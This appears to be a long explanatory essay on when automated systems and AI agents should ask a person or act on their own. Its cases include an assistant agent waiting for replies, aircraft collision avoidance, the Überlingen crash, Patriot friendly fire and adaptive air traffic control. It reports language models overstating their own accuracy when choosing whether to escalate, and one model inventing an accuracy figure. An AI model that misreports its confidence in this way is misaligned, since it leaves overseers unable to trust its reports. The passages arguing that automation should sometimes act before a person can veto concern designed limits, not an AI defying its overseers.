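Having a deadline matters more in this example than setting it exactly, since stopping two minutes early is only 0.13 worse. Friday's five-minute limit was reasonable for a user at a desk, who took five minutes to reply on average, but Friday's action when the limit ran out caused trouble.

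How long the software should wait depends on how quickly people reply. When Friday contacted people on a handheld device, they took an hour on average to respond. If the dispatcher were that slow, waiting would gain only 7 ÷ 60, or about 0.12 per minute, and the software should stop waiting after 35 seconds.

A deadline also depends on the penalty for each minute of delay rising over time. If one train stands at the junction throughout, each minute adds a penalty of 1, which is always less than 1.4, so the software should wait until it gets a reply. If two trains stand there, each minute adds 2, and it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues proved that, in general, if the penalty per minute does not rise and the chance of a reply does not fall, an AI that was right to ask never gains a reason to stop waiting. In practice the chance of a reply usually falls, which is a reason to stop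 sooner. For example, a dispatcher who has said nothing for seven minutes may well have left the desk.

The same figures can be used to decide whether to delay the decision. Suppose that after seven minutes the software can clear the queue by sending the waiting trains along a slower line. This returns it to its starting position, where its expected loss is 6.77, compared with 10 if it acts. Clearing the queue is therefore worthwhile if the loss from rerouting the trains is less than about 3.2. But if that loss stays the same each time, the calculation will recommend clearing the queue again seven minutes later, and again after that. A sensible rule can postpone a meeting 50 times in this way, so the loss assigned to each postponement has to reflect the earlier ones.

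Scerri and colleagues also found that as they raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked more often at first and then less often. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was small, because its mistakes also did little harm, but when the penalty was very large it could not risk a question going unanswered.

### When a person cannot decide in time

Some decisions leave no time even for a short question. In *Adaptive Automation*, Toshiyuki Inagaki (2003) analysed one of them, whether to stop or continue when an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. Before each flight, the crew has a *take-off decision speed* (V1), which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, but above it the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

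The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and begin to slow the aircraft. The pilot may hesitate because the alert may be false, and because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

Inagaki built a probability model that included false alerts, misunderstandings, hesitation and the costs of wrong or late decisions. He compared the expected loss with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge, and found that neither should always have authority:

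- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

This challenges the principle that a person must always have the final say. The time budget for a veto raised the same problem, but Inagaki's model also accounts for errors. Automation that sometimes acts on a false alert can still do less harm than a person who decides correctly but too late.

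In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the automation. If the pilot is to have authority at all times, Inagaki calculated that the display needs to show "Go" or "Abort" directly. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can make mistakes in working out which applies.

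The case for letting automation decide is strongest where experts can settle the right response in advance, as they can with V1. It is much weaker for deciding whether a train may skip a station, since no similar rule exists and the dispatcher may have information the software lacks. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered automation with decision authority necessary for safety in time-critical situations, but cautioned that it was not obvious whether people would accept it.

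### Testing the assumptions

The railway example gives precise answers because it takes its inputs for granted. Small changes to them can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Loss if the AI acts | Loss if it asks, before delay | Delay cost that asking can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The operator only checks the AI's proposal, and misses 59% of its errors | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
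| The operator errs 12% of the time under pressure | 10 | 12 | None |
| An error costs 20 instead of 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

**Known error rates.** Software that errs 10% of the time on average may err 2.5% of the time in four fifths of cases and 40% of the time in the rest. If it can distinguish the easy cases from the hard ones, it should act alone in the easy cases, where it errs less often than the dispatcher, and ask about the hard ones.

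Language models are often poor at estimating their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then to choose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. The models' average accuracy was 75% to 80%, but the accuracy implied by their choices ranged from 76% to 97%. They were overconfident in about two thirds of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimate was about right on average only because it was far too low on some tasks and too high on others.

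The models also escalated cases at different levels of risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model the likely accuracy of a prediction and calculated the accuracy at which it would escalate half its cases to a person. This threshold was below 60% for some models and above 90% for others. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the threshold, so replacing one model with another could change, without warning, how often an operator is asked.

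When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers stated the penalties and let it reason for longer. They also trained a small model to work through the calculation step by step, after which it was right almost every time. But when it wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic is easy to teach, so the designer's main task is to supply measured error rates.

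**Independent errors.** If the dispatcher checked the software's proposals and the two made unrelated mistakes, the dispatcher would miss only 3% of the software's errors, and the expected loss would fall to 0.3. That estimate is far too low if both rely on the same faulty sensor, or if the proposal influences the dispatcher. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, hurried participants followed 59% of the bad advice they saw before answering. At that rate, checking would leave an expected loss of 5.9, even if the dispatcher never rejected a correct proposal. The operator's error rates should therefore come from cases in which the AI would ask, with the same information on the screen.

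**Steady accuracy under pressure.** Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who replied would be right. The dispatcher's 3% error rate in the railway example may also reflect a quiet afternoon. If the dispatcher errs 12% of the time in a rush, asking has an expected loss of 12 before any delay is counted, and the software should act even if the dispatcher could answer instantly. Without delay, asking and acting break even when the dispatcher's error rate is 10%, the same as the software's.

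Some rules for AI agents assume that the person they ask is always right. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, the AI asks when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If asking costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 95%, so software that is right 90% of the time will ask. With the hurried dispatcher, it would lose an average of 17 by asking, compared with 10 by acting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 with the reliability of whoever receives the question. For an AI that has finished its own analysis, the threshold is then 92% with the calm dispatcher and 83% with the hurried one, so the same software asks the calm dispatcher but not the hurried one.

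An operator who errs 12% of the time when rushed may err only 3% of the time with a few more minutes. Before removing the operator from the decision, a designer should check whether the AI could ask earlier or gain more time.

**The calculation needs a single agreed cost of error**, so someone has to decide that a wrong route costs 100. If they chose 20 instead, asking would be worth at most 1.4 minutes of one train's time, and if they chose 1,000, it would be worth up to 70 minutes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, measured the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error as the business a company would lose when customers left. Putting both in money makes the calculation possible, but it counts harm to a user only if that harm drives customers away.

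Even people with the same goal can disagree about what to minimise. Inagaki reports a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. The procedure took the least time when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it, but mental workload was lowest when the automation acted and then informed the operator. Someone has to decide how much speed matters relative to workload before anyone can calculate which design is better.

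When people disagree about how bad an outcome would be, a designer can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest estimates that anyone involved would defend. If the answer changes, the people accountable for the outcome should settle the figure; otherwise, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Some actions are better ruled out. Users of the Electric Elves could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and their assistant agent, Friday, then looked for the best plan within those limits.

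### When language-model agents should ask

People often give language-model agents incomplete instructions, so what the user wants can be unclear even to a highly capable agent. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent list what the user might mean and estimate the probability of each meaning. For each question it could ask, the agent considers the possible answers and calculates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

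This differs from asking until the agent is confident, because information has value only if it could change what the agent does. For example, a travel agent may not know whether its user is flying to London for work or on holiday, but asking is worthless if the same flight is best either way. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping.

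An agent may also learn by acting and being corrected. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added this possibility to the calculation. When simulated users could correct an answer, the agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods in that test needed more. In simulated cooking tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not close this gap with more reasoning effort, and they asked for fewer clarifications as that effort rose.

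Language models simulated the users in these tests and always replied, whereas real users may ignore a question or miss a mistake. Mistakes were also easier to correct in this task than they would be in train dispatching, for example. A user can easily send back a poor answer, but a dispatcher cannot call back a train once it has passed the junction.

An answer can also lose value during a long task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through, almost as high as when they had it from the start, and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. At 70%, the information no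 longer helped. Missing input data, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In a set of office tasks, the timing of the goal made no reliable difference, and in programming tasks even very late information raised success from 46% to 71%. These results do not support, as a general rule, the claim in the paper's summary that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. They do show that the value of a reply may change over time, whereas the deadline calculation assumed a constant 7. When that value falls as the agent builds on a wrong guess, the agent should ask sooner and stop waiting sooner.

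When agents could choose when to ask questions, those that asked did so, on average, around the middle of a task. In 100 office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of its 100 tasks, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, so a designer should measure how often and when the current model asks before relying on it to ask in time.

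## Decisions made in seconds

When a decision must be made in seconds, designers have to give a machine some of the steps an operator would otherwise take. Four systems do this in different ways.

| Pattern | System | Who has authority | Time the person gets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine instructs, the human acts | Airborne collision avoidance | The machine's instruction outranks the controller's, and the pilot carries it out | 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre | The pilot ignores the instruction or does the opposite |
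| The machine acts, the human can override | Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters | The pilot until the last instant, then the machine unless the pilot overrides it | Almost none | The aircraft pulls up needlessly, or fails to pull up |
| The machine hands control back | Conditionally automated driving | The car until the driver takes over | About 10 seconds | The driver takes the wheel before understanding the traffic |
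| The human may veto | Patriot air defence | The crew, on paper | About a minute in one fatal case | The crew lets a wrong classification stand |

### Collision avoidance in the air

Flight planning and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart. If both fail, a system on board the aircraft instructs the pilot directly. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the established one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), chooses an instruction:

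1. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and extends each flight path in a straight line.
2. If another aircraft will soon be too close, it warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger is greater, it prepares an instruction.
3. It calculates the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance.
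4. It issues the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough distance.

If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that they don't send both pilots the same way. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, the system warns pilots of traffic 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest and gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before. Pilots must begin to respond to the instruction within five seconds, or within two and a half if the system strengthens or reverses it.

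Five seconds is enough because the pilot has little to work out. TCAS interprets the situation and chooses the response, steps that took eight of the twelve seconds in the earlier time budget for a veto. However, the pilot cannot check the instruction. EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot who sees an aircraft outside may be looking at the wrong one, and that the other aircraft may be responding to an instruction of its own.

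### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructed the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
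|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew are already starting down |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS wants a climb. The commander replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeats the order to descend |
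| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the crews took instructions from different sources, and the controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered, nor did TCAS receive the controller's instructions.

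The crews had no clear rule for this conflict. BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The commander therefore had a reason to trust the controller, and had about three seconds to reconsider.

Earlier defences had also failed. One controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller did not know it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning but could not get through by telephone. A person could easily have solved the problem with two minutes left, but the controller handling the two workstations correctly observed that the aircraft were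 too close with only 43 seconds left, and the resulting instruction made matters worse.

BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever the controller says. This is now a legal duty, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Pilots may still refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. BFU also wanted TCAS instructions to appear automatically on controllers' screens. Some countries have introduced this, but EUROCONTROL notes that there are no international rules for using it, so controllers still depend on a radio call from a busy crew.

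### Watching for the next failure

Mid-air collisions are too rare to show whether pilots are following the rule, so radar recordings are more useful. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined recordings from core European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly the instructions correctly. EUROCONTROL attributes the most serious errors to misread displays, deference to the controller and pilots' trust in their own judgement. A wrong response hampers the other aircraft's system and can leave both aircraft worse off than if one had carried no TCAS.

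Another early sign is a crew flying with the system set to give traffic warnings but no instructions. This happened on about 0.6% of European flights above 10,000 feet, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. A high rate of alerts that pilots consider unnecessary is also a sign, and can lead them to doubt later alerts. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, accounts for many possible movements of the other aircraft instead of assuming it will fly in a straight line. In European validation studies, it issued about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS, and its safety advantage was greatest when one of the pilots did not comply.

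EUROCONTROL estimates from its models that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 20, and that its performance depends most on how pilots respond. Katz and colleagues report that the collision rate for jet transports has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours, although better radar and air traffic control account for part of the drop.

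Some manufacturers now automate the response. On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre while the crew monitor it. About a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft operated with this function by September 2021. It removes the pilot's delay and the risk of the pilot manoeuvring in the wrong direction. Fighter aircraft already use a similar approach to avoid hitting the ground.

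### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. A pilot who has passed out cannot follow an instruction to climb, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and, at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Defence Blog notes that an override is available. The F-35A version first prompts the pilot to act, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

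Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge for as long as a pilot could still recover, and acts only when there is no time left for anyone to deliberate. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened earlier would constantly interrupt them. The pilot can override the system if it is wrong, for example about the aircraft's position, but a pilot who delays a correct pull-up to think it over will hit the ground.

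The US Air Force first fielded the system on F-16s in 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Air Combat Command reported that earlier testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The number of saves is open to argument. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was sure of only one. Even the lower counts are good evidence that the pattern works, since each save involved an aircraft that was about to crash.

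Avoiding the ground suits automation unusually well because the terrain does not move, nobody has to decide whether to avoid it, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm. Avoiding another aircraft is harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions that passed flight tests in 2017 but at the time lacked a suitable data link for sharing positions between aircraft.

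A squadron should check the records of ordinary flights for signs of trouble. Needless pull-ups and frequent overrides suggest that the system is interfering, and pilots who find it a nuisance may switch it off. If pilots begin their own recoveries later than they used to, that would suggest they have started to rely on the system to rescue them.

### When the car hands control back

In conditionally automated (Level 3) driving, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may look away from the road. When the car reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it begins to stop.

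The largest meta-analysis of takeover times, published by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues in 2019, covered 129 studies. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels nearly 100 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 360 metres in ten. Response times varied more between drivers in experiments with longer averages, so a time limit that suits the average driver may be far too short for the slowest.

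Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they:

- were holding a device such as a phone
- were doing a task that required them to look away from the road
- had not already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- received only a visual request, or none, instead of a sound or vibration
- faced a less urgent situation

The last finding shows why a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In an emergency, people grab the wheel quickly because they must, whether or not they understand what is happening. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who could resume control without urgency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis, which considered both the timing and quality of takeovers, also found that doing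 other tasks could make takeovers worse.

Most of this research used driving simulators and participants who expected something to happen, so drivers on a long, uneventful journey may do worse. Ten seconds may not be enough for them to judge whether the next lane is free. A car that requests a takeover should therefore keep its lane and following distance until the driver is steering steadily, and be able to stop safely if the driver never responds. Manufacturers can watch for requests that expire unanswered, and for hard braking or jerky steering just after a takeover, which may show that the driver resumed control before they were ready, even if no crash followed.

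### Patriot and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies what the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and eleven days later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

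The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to home in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying it as friendly, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence. The criteria for that type of missile were broad because they had to cover many weapons used around the world, and the crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The battery was also still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they could see supported the software's incorrect classification.

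The F/A-18 case involved even less of a decision. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military autonomy, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

A 2005 Defense Science Board report found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks in the main phase of the war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even extremely accurate software can still need checking. For example, if all those flights had come within range and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside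 nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, traced the losses to how the Army had automated the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that the Army had handed tasks to the software without working out what job remained for the crew, and then trained crews in routine drills that did not prepare them to question the software. In his view, such a system is fully automatic in practice if the crew supervising it is inadequately trained. The clearest early sign was that misclassifications had appeared in earlier tests and neither the software nor the training had dealt with them adequately. Another would be a crew that approves every target in exercises, especially if the exercises never include a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as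 hostile.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in debates about weapons that select their own targets. Critics argue that a person with only a short time to veto an attack does not have such control. The roboticist Noel Sharkey set out five levels of human control over weapons and rejected the one in which a program picks a target and a person has limited time to veto it. People tend to accept what a computer proposes, and a time limit leaves them little chance to look for contrary evidence. If they hesitate too long, the weapon fires.

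Critics also object that an operator with a five-second veto may take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to influence. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe the same problem in aviation. They call it a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one party is allowed to act but another answers for the outcome. The responsible person then has to monitor the other party, which adds work.

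Defenders reply that people exercise the most important control before a weapon fires. A 2012 US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept that wording when it revised the directive in 2023. The National Academies cite a congressional analysis that says the policy requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not real-time control. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof similarly argued in 2019 that military control is spread across a long process of planning and targeting, of which firing is only one part. On this view, a commander who restricts a system to incoming missiles, over one base, during an attack, has already made the important judgement, and requiring another for each missile could get people on the base killed.

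Auto GCAS partly supports the defenders. Nobody approves its pull-ups, and its designers exercised control by deciding exactly when it may act. Experts can also settle the right response for the take-off decision beforehand. But a limit set in advance works only if everything within it calls for the same response. Terrain meets that condition, and a short circuit on a power line almost always does. The category "anything that looks like a missile" did not meet it over Iraq, because a Tornado could look like one. Both the Patriot crews' vetoes and the limits that should have made those vetoes unnecessary failed.

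Designers also cannot foresee every situation. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions featured in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Because the analysis covers only incidents that pilots rescued, it does not measure how often people make things worse. It does show that human judgement remains valuable after planning ends, provided people have time to use it.

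The two views ask different things of a designer. Someone who accepts the critics' argument has to:

- make the window longer than the time that busy operators need, as measured in tests
- give operators evidence that does not come from the same sensors and software as the proposal
- make inaction the default, so that the system does nothing without a decision
- insert wrong proposals into exercises and count how many the operators stop
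- keep the system out of any role in which it cannot meet these conditions

Someone who accepts the defenders' argument has to:

- write down where, when, for how long and against what the system may act
- test it on harmless things that resemble its targets
- make permission expire when the conditions behind it change
- name the person who set the limits and will answer for them
- tell operators that their stop button is a safeguard against obvious faults, so that nobody counts it as a review of each decision

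The International Committee of the Red Cross combined parts of both lists in 2021, when it called for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as effective supervision with the ability to intervene. This is the more prudent approach for weapons, because each kind of control can catch some failures of the other. But if a missile will arrive in ten seconds, the designer has to rely on the limits, and should narrow them until a mistake within them is very unlikely. Over Iraq, that could have meant allowing automatic fire only during a missile attack and requiring a crew's decision the rest of the time, when almost everything on the radar was friendly.

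## Work that shifts over minutes

An operator who has minutes instead of seconds can hand over some of the work before it becomes too much. In air traffic control, a controller and an AI can keep a fixed split by timeframe, with one handling current traffic and the other preparing for upcoming traffic, or they can reallocate tasks as the load rises and falls. Reallocation can relieve a busy controller but makes it harder to know who is doing what.

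### Executive and planner controllers

In most of Europe, two controllers share each sector, the block of airspace they are responsible for. The *executive controller* talks to pilots, issues clearances and keeps aircraft apart. The *planner controller* agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors on how flights will enter and leave, looks for risks in the approaching traffic and makes a plan for the executive to follow. The planner also backs up the executive.

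Controllers' software covers a similar range of timeframes. Finck, in *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, describes three tools already in use:

- *Medium-term conflict detection* uses flight plans and clearances to warn of possible conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead.
- The *tactical controller tool* looks 5 to 8 minutes ahead and shows whether a clearance would resolve a conflict.
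- *Short-term conflict alert* uses surveillance data to warn that two aircraft may come too close within one or two minutes.

An AI could take on the planner's role fairly easily. Its plans would concern traffic that is still some way off, so the executive would have time to reject them, and neither partner would have to keep track of changing roles. But the two jobs are not always busy at the same time, which is a weakness of a fixed split. Finck describes this problem in *flight-centric control*, a concept that abolishes sectors and has controllers follow individual flights across a large airspace. One planner can then serve several executives. A planner who always serves the same executives may sit idle when none of them needs coordination, while flexible assignment keeps planners' workload steadier.

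### From a human pair to a digital controller

Finck works at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which is trying to relieve a shortage of controllers. The roadmap has four stages:

- **Stage 0:** an executive and a planner work with today's tools.
- **Stage 1:** the same pair gets better decision support.
- **Stage 2:** one person does both jobs with that support.
- **Stage 3:** one person works with a digital controller, which handles simpler tasks by itself and displays every decision on the person's radar screen.

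In the last stage, the human and the AI divide the work by difficulty, and the AI does not take the planner's role. In Finck's example, the machine first takes the flights that are cruising level without conflicts, while the human handles conflicts and complicated climbs and descents. The human therefore has to think about both the next minute and the next 20 minutes.

DLR has tested the second stage. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025) compares a lone controller with a team of two in an autumn 2023 simulation at two traffic levels. The lone controller had six support tools. One automatically accepted neighbouring sectors' requests that caused no conflict, normally the planner's job, and another highlighted aircraft that needed attention. The researchers found no harm to safety, workload, situation awareness or efficiency with traffic at 80% of the sector's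 declared maximum, and calculated that the arrangement could raise cost efficiency by 40%.

The researchers tested only normal conditions and assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link and reply about as fast as by voice. A second controller, such as the planner, is most valuable when something goes wrong, so a test without emergencies leaves out much of what the planner contributes. At Überlingen, one controller was covering two workstations with nobody to catch the mistake.

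Hunger and Materne (2025), in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation Versus Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, found no significant difference between the workload ratings of lone controllers and teams. When traffic rose by 10%, average workload rose by 14% in teams and 10% for lone controllers. Such a small increase in traffic cannot show what happens near the limit, so these results are not enough to conclude that one person copes with a surge better than two.

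For the third stage, DLR built the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which carries out some tasks itself and coordinates with the human controller on who does what. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic in simulations than a sector's current maximum. The result is promising, but 25% is the best case, and the announcement does not give the human's workload at that traffic level.

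The human controller also has to take over when a flight becomes too difficult for the digital controller. *Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen* (Diedrich, 2026) examines how the digital controller should hand the aircraft back. This is likely to happen when traffic is complicated, so a human controller who could manage the extra 25% only with DIRC's help may have no capacity left to accept the aircraft.

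Earlier forecasts of automated air traffic control are a reason for caution. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a 1969 US plan to introduce highly automated systems between 1995 and 2020. Planners later expected such systems to automate 75% to 80% of tasks. In 1987, two other forecasters expected computers to generate routine clearances and send them directly to aircraft after 1995. Controllers of high-altitude traffic still do most of this work themselves.

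### How CODA shifts tasks

CODA, short for Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, is a European research project and the name of the assistant it developed. The assistant offers to take tasks when it expects the controller to become busy. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, first drew up fourteen adaptation strategies from earlier research and interviews with operational experts. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, then set out a detailed policy with three modes:

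| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task and allows a short time for a veto | CODA takes the task |

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. More modes would be harder to track, and two could not separate a recommendation from an action.

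CODA may take only support tasks, such as preparing a transponder code change or a handover to the next sector. The task must have no immediate effect on separation, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. Whether an instruction qualifies depends on the situation. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. It may not take any flight involved in a suspected conflict.

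In this design, when CODA "takes" a task, the task's card moves to CODA's side of the screen, with a reason and a button for taking it back. CODA gains no authority to issue separation clearances or to talk freely to pilots.

CODA chooses the mode from three indices:

- *Traffic* covers the number of aircraft, arrivals in the sector and converging flights.
- *Task load* covers routine tasks that are pending and the controller's recent actions.
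- *Controller state* combines estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, based on physical signals and behaviour. A high value means that the controller needs more support.

Each index has a current and a predicted level, scored as 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. CODA combines the two levels into one score for each index:

S = w_c × X_c + w_p × X_p

Here X_c is the current level, X_p is the predicted level, and the weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. A larger w_p makes CODA act earlier but rely more on its forecast. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode.

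CODA has separate thresholds for moving up and down, and a score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum *dwell time* before the mode changes. Both rules are meant to stop CODA from switching back and forth. Veyrié and colleagues leave the values to be set for each sector.

### A busy ten minutes

Suppose a designer gives the current level a weight of 0.4 and the predicted level 0.6. CODA moves up to Proactive-Light at a score of 2.0 and to Proactive-Strong at 2.5, both after 30 seconds. It moves down from Proactive-Strong at 2.2 and from Proactive-Light at 1.6, both after 60 seconds. The clock restarts after each change. All these figures are illustrative.

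Traffic is now at 2, and CODA predicts that it will reach 3:

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6

Task load and controller state both score 1.0, so traffic determines the mode. The table shows the next ten minutes with and without a reliable estimate of the controller's state.

| Time | Traffic now, predicted | Score | Mode with a reliable estimate | Mode without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 2, 3 | 2.6 | Manual | Manual |
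| 0:30 | 2, 3 | 2.6 | Proactive-Light | Proactive-Light |
| 1:00 | 2, 3 | 2.6 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Light |
| 5:00 | 3, 2 | 2.4 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Light |
| 8:00 | 2, 1 | 1.4 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Light |
| 9:00 | 2, 1 | 1.4 | Proactive-Light | Manual |
| 10:00 | 2, 1 | 1.4 | Manual | Manual |

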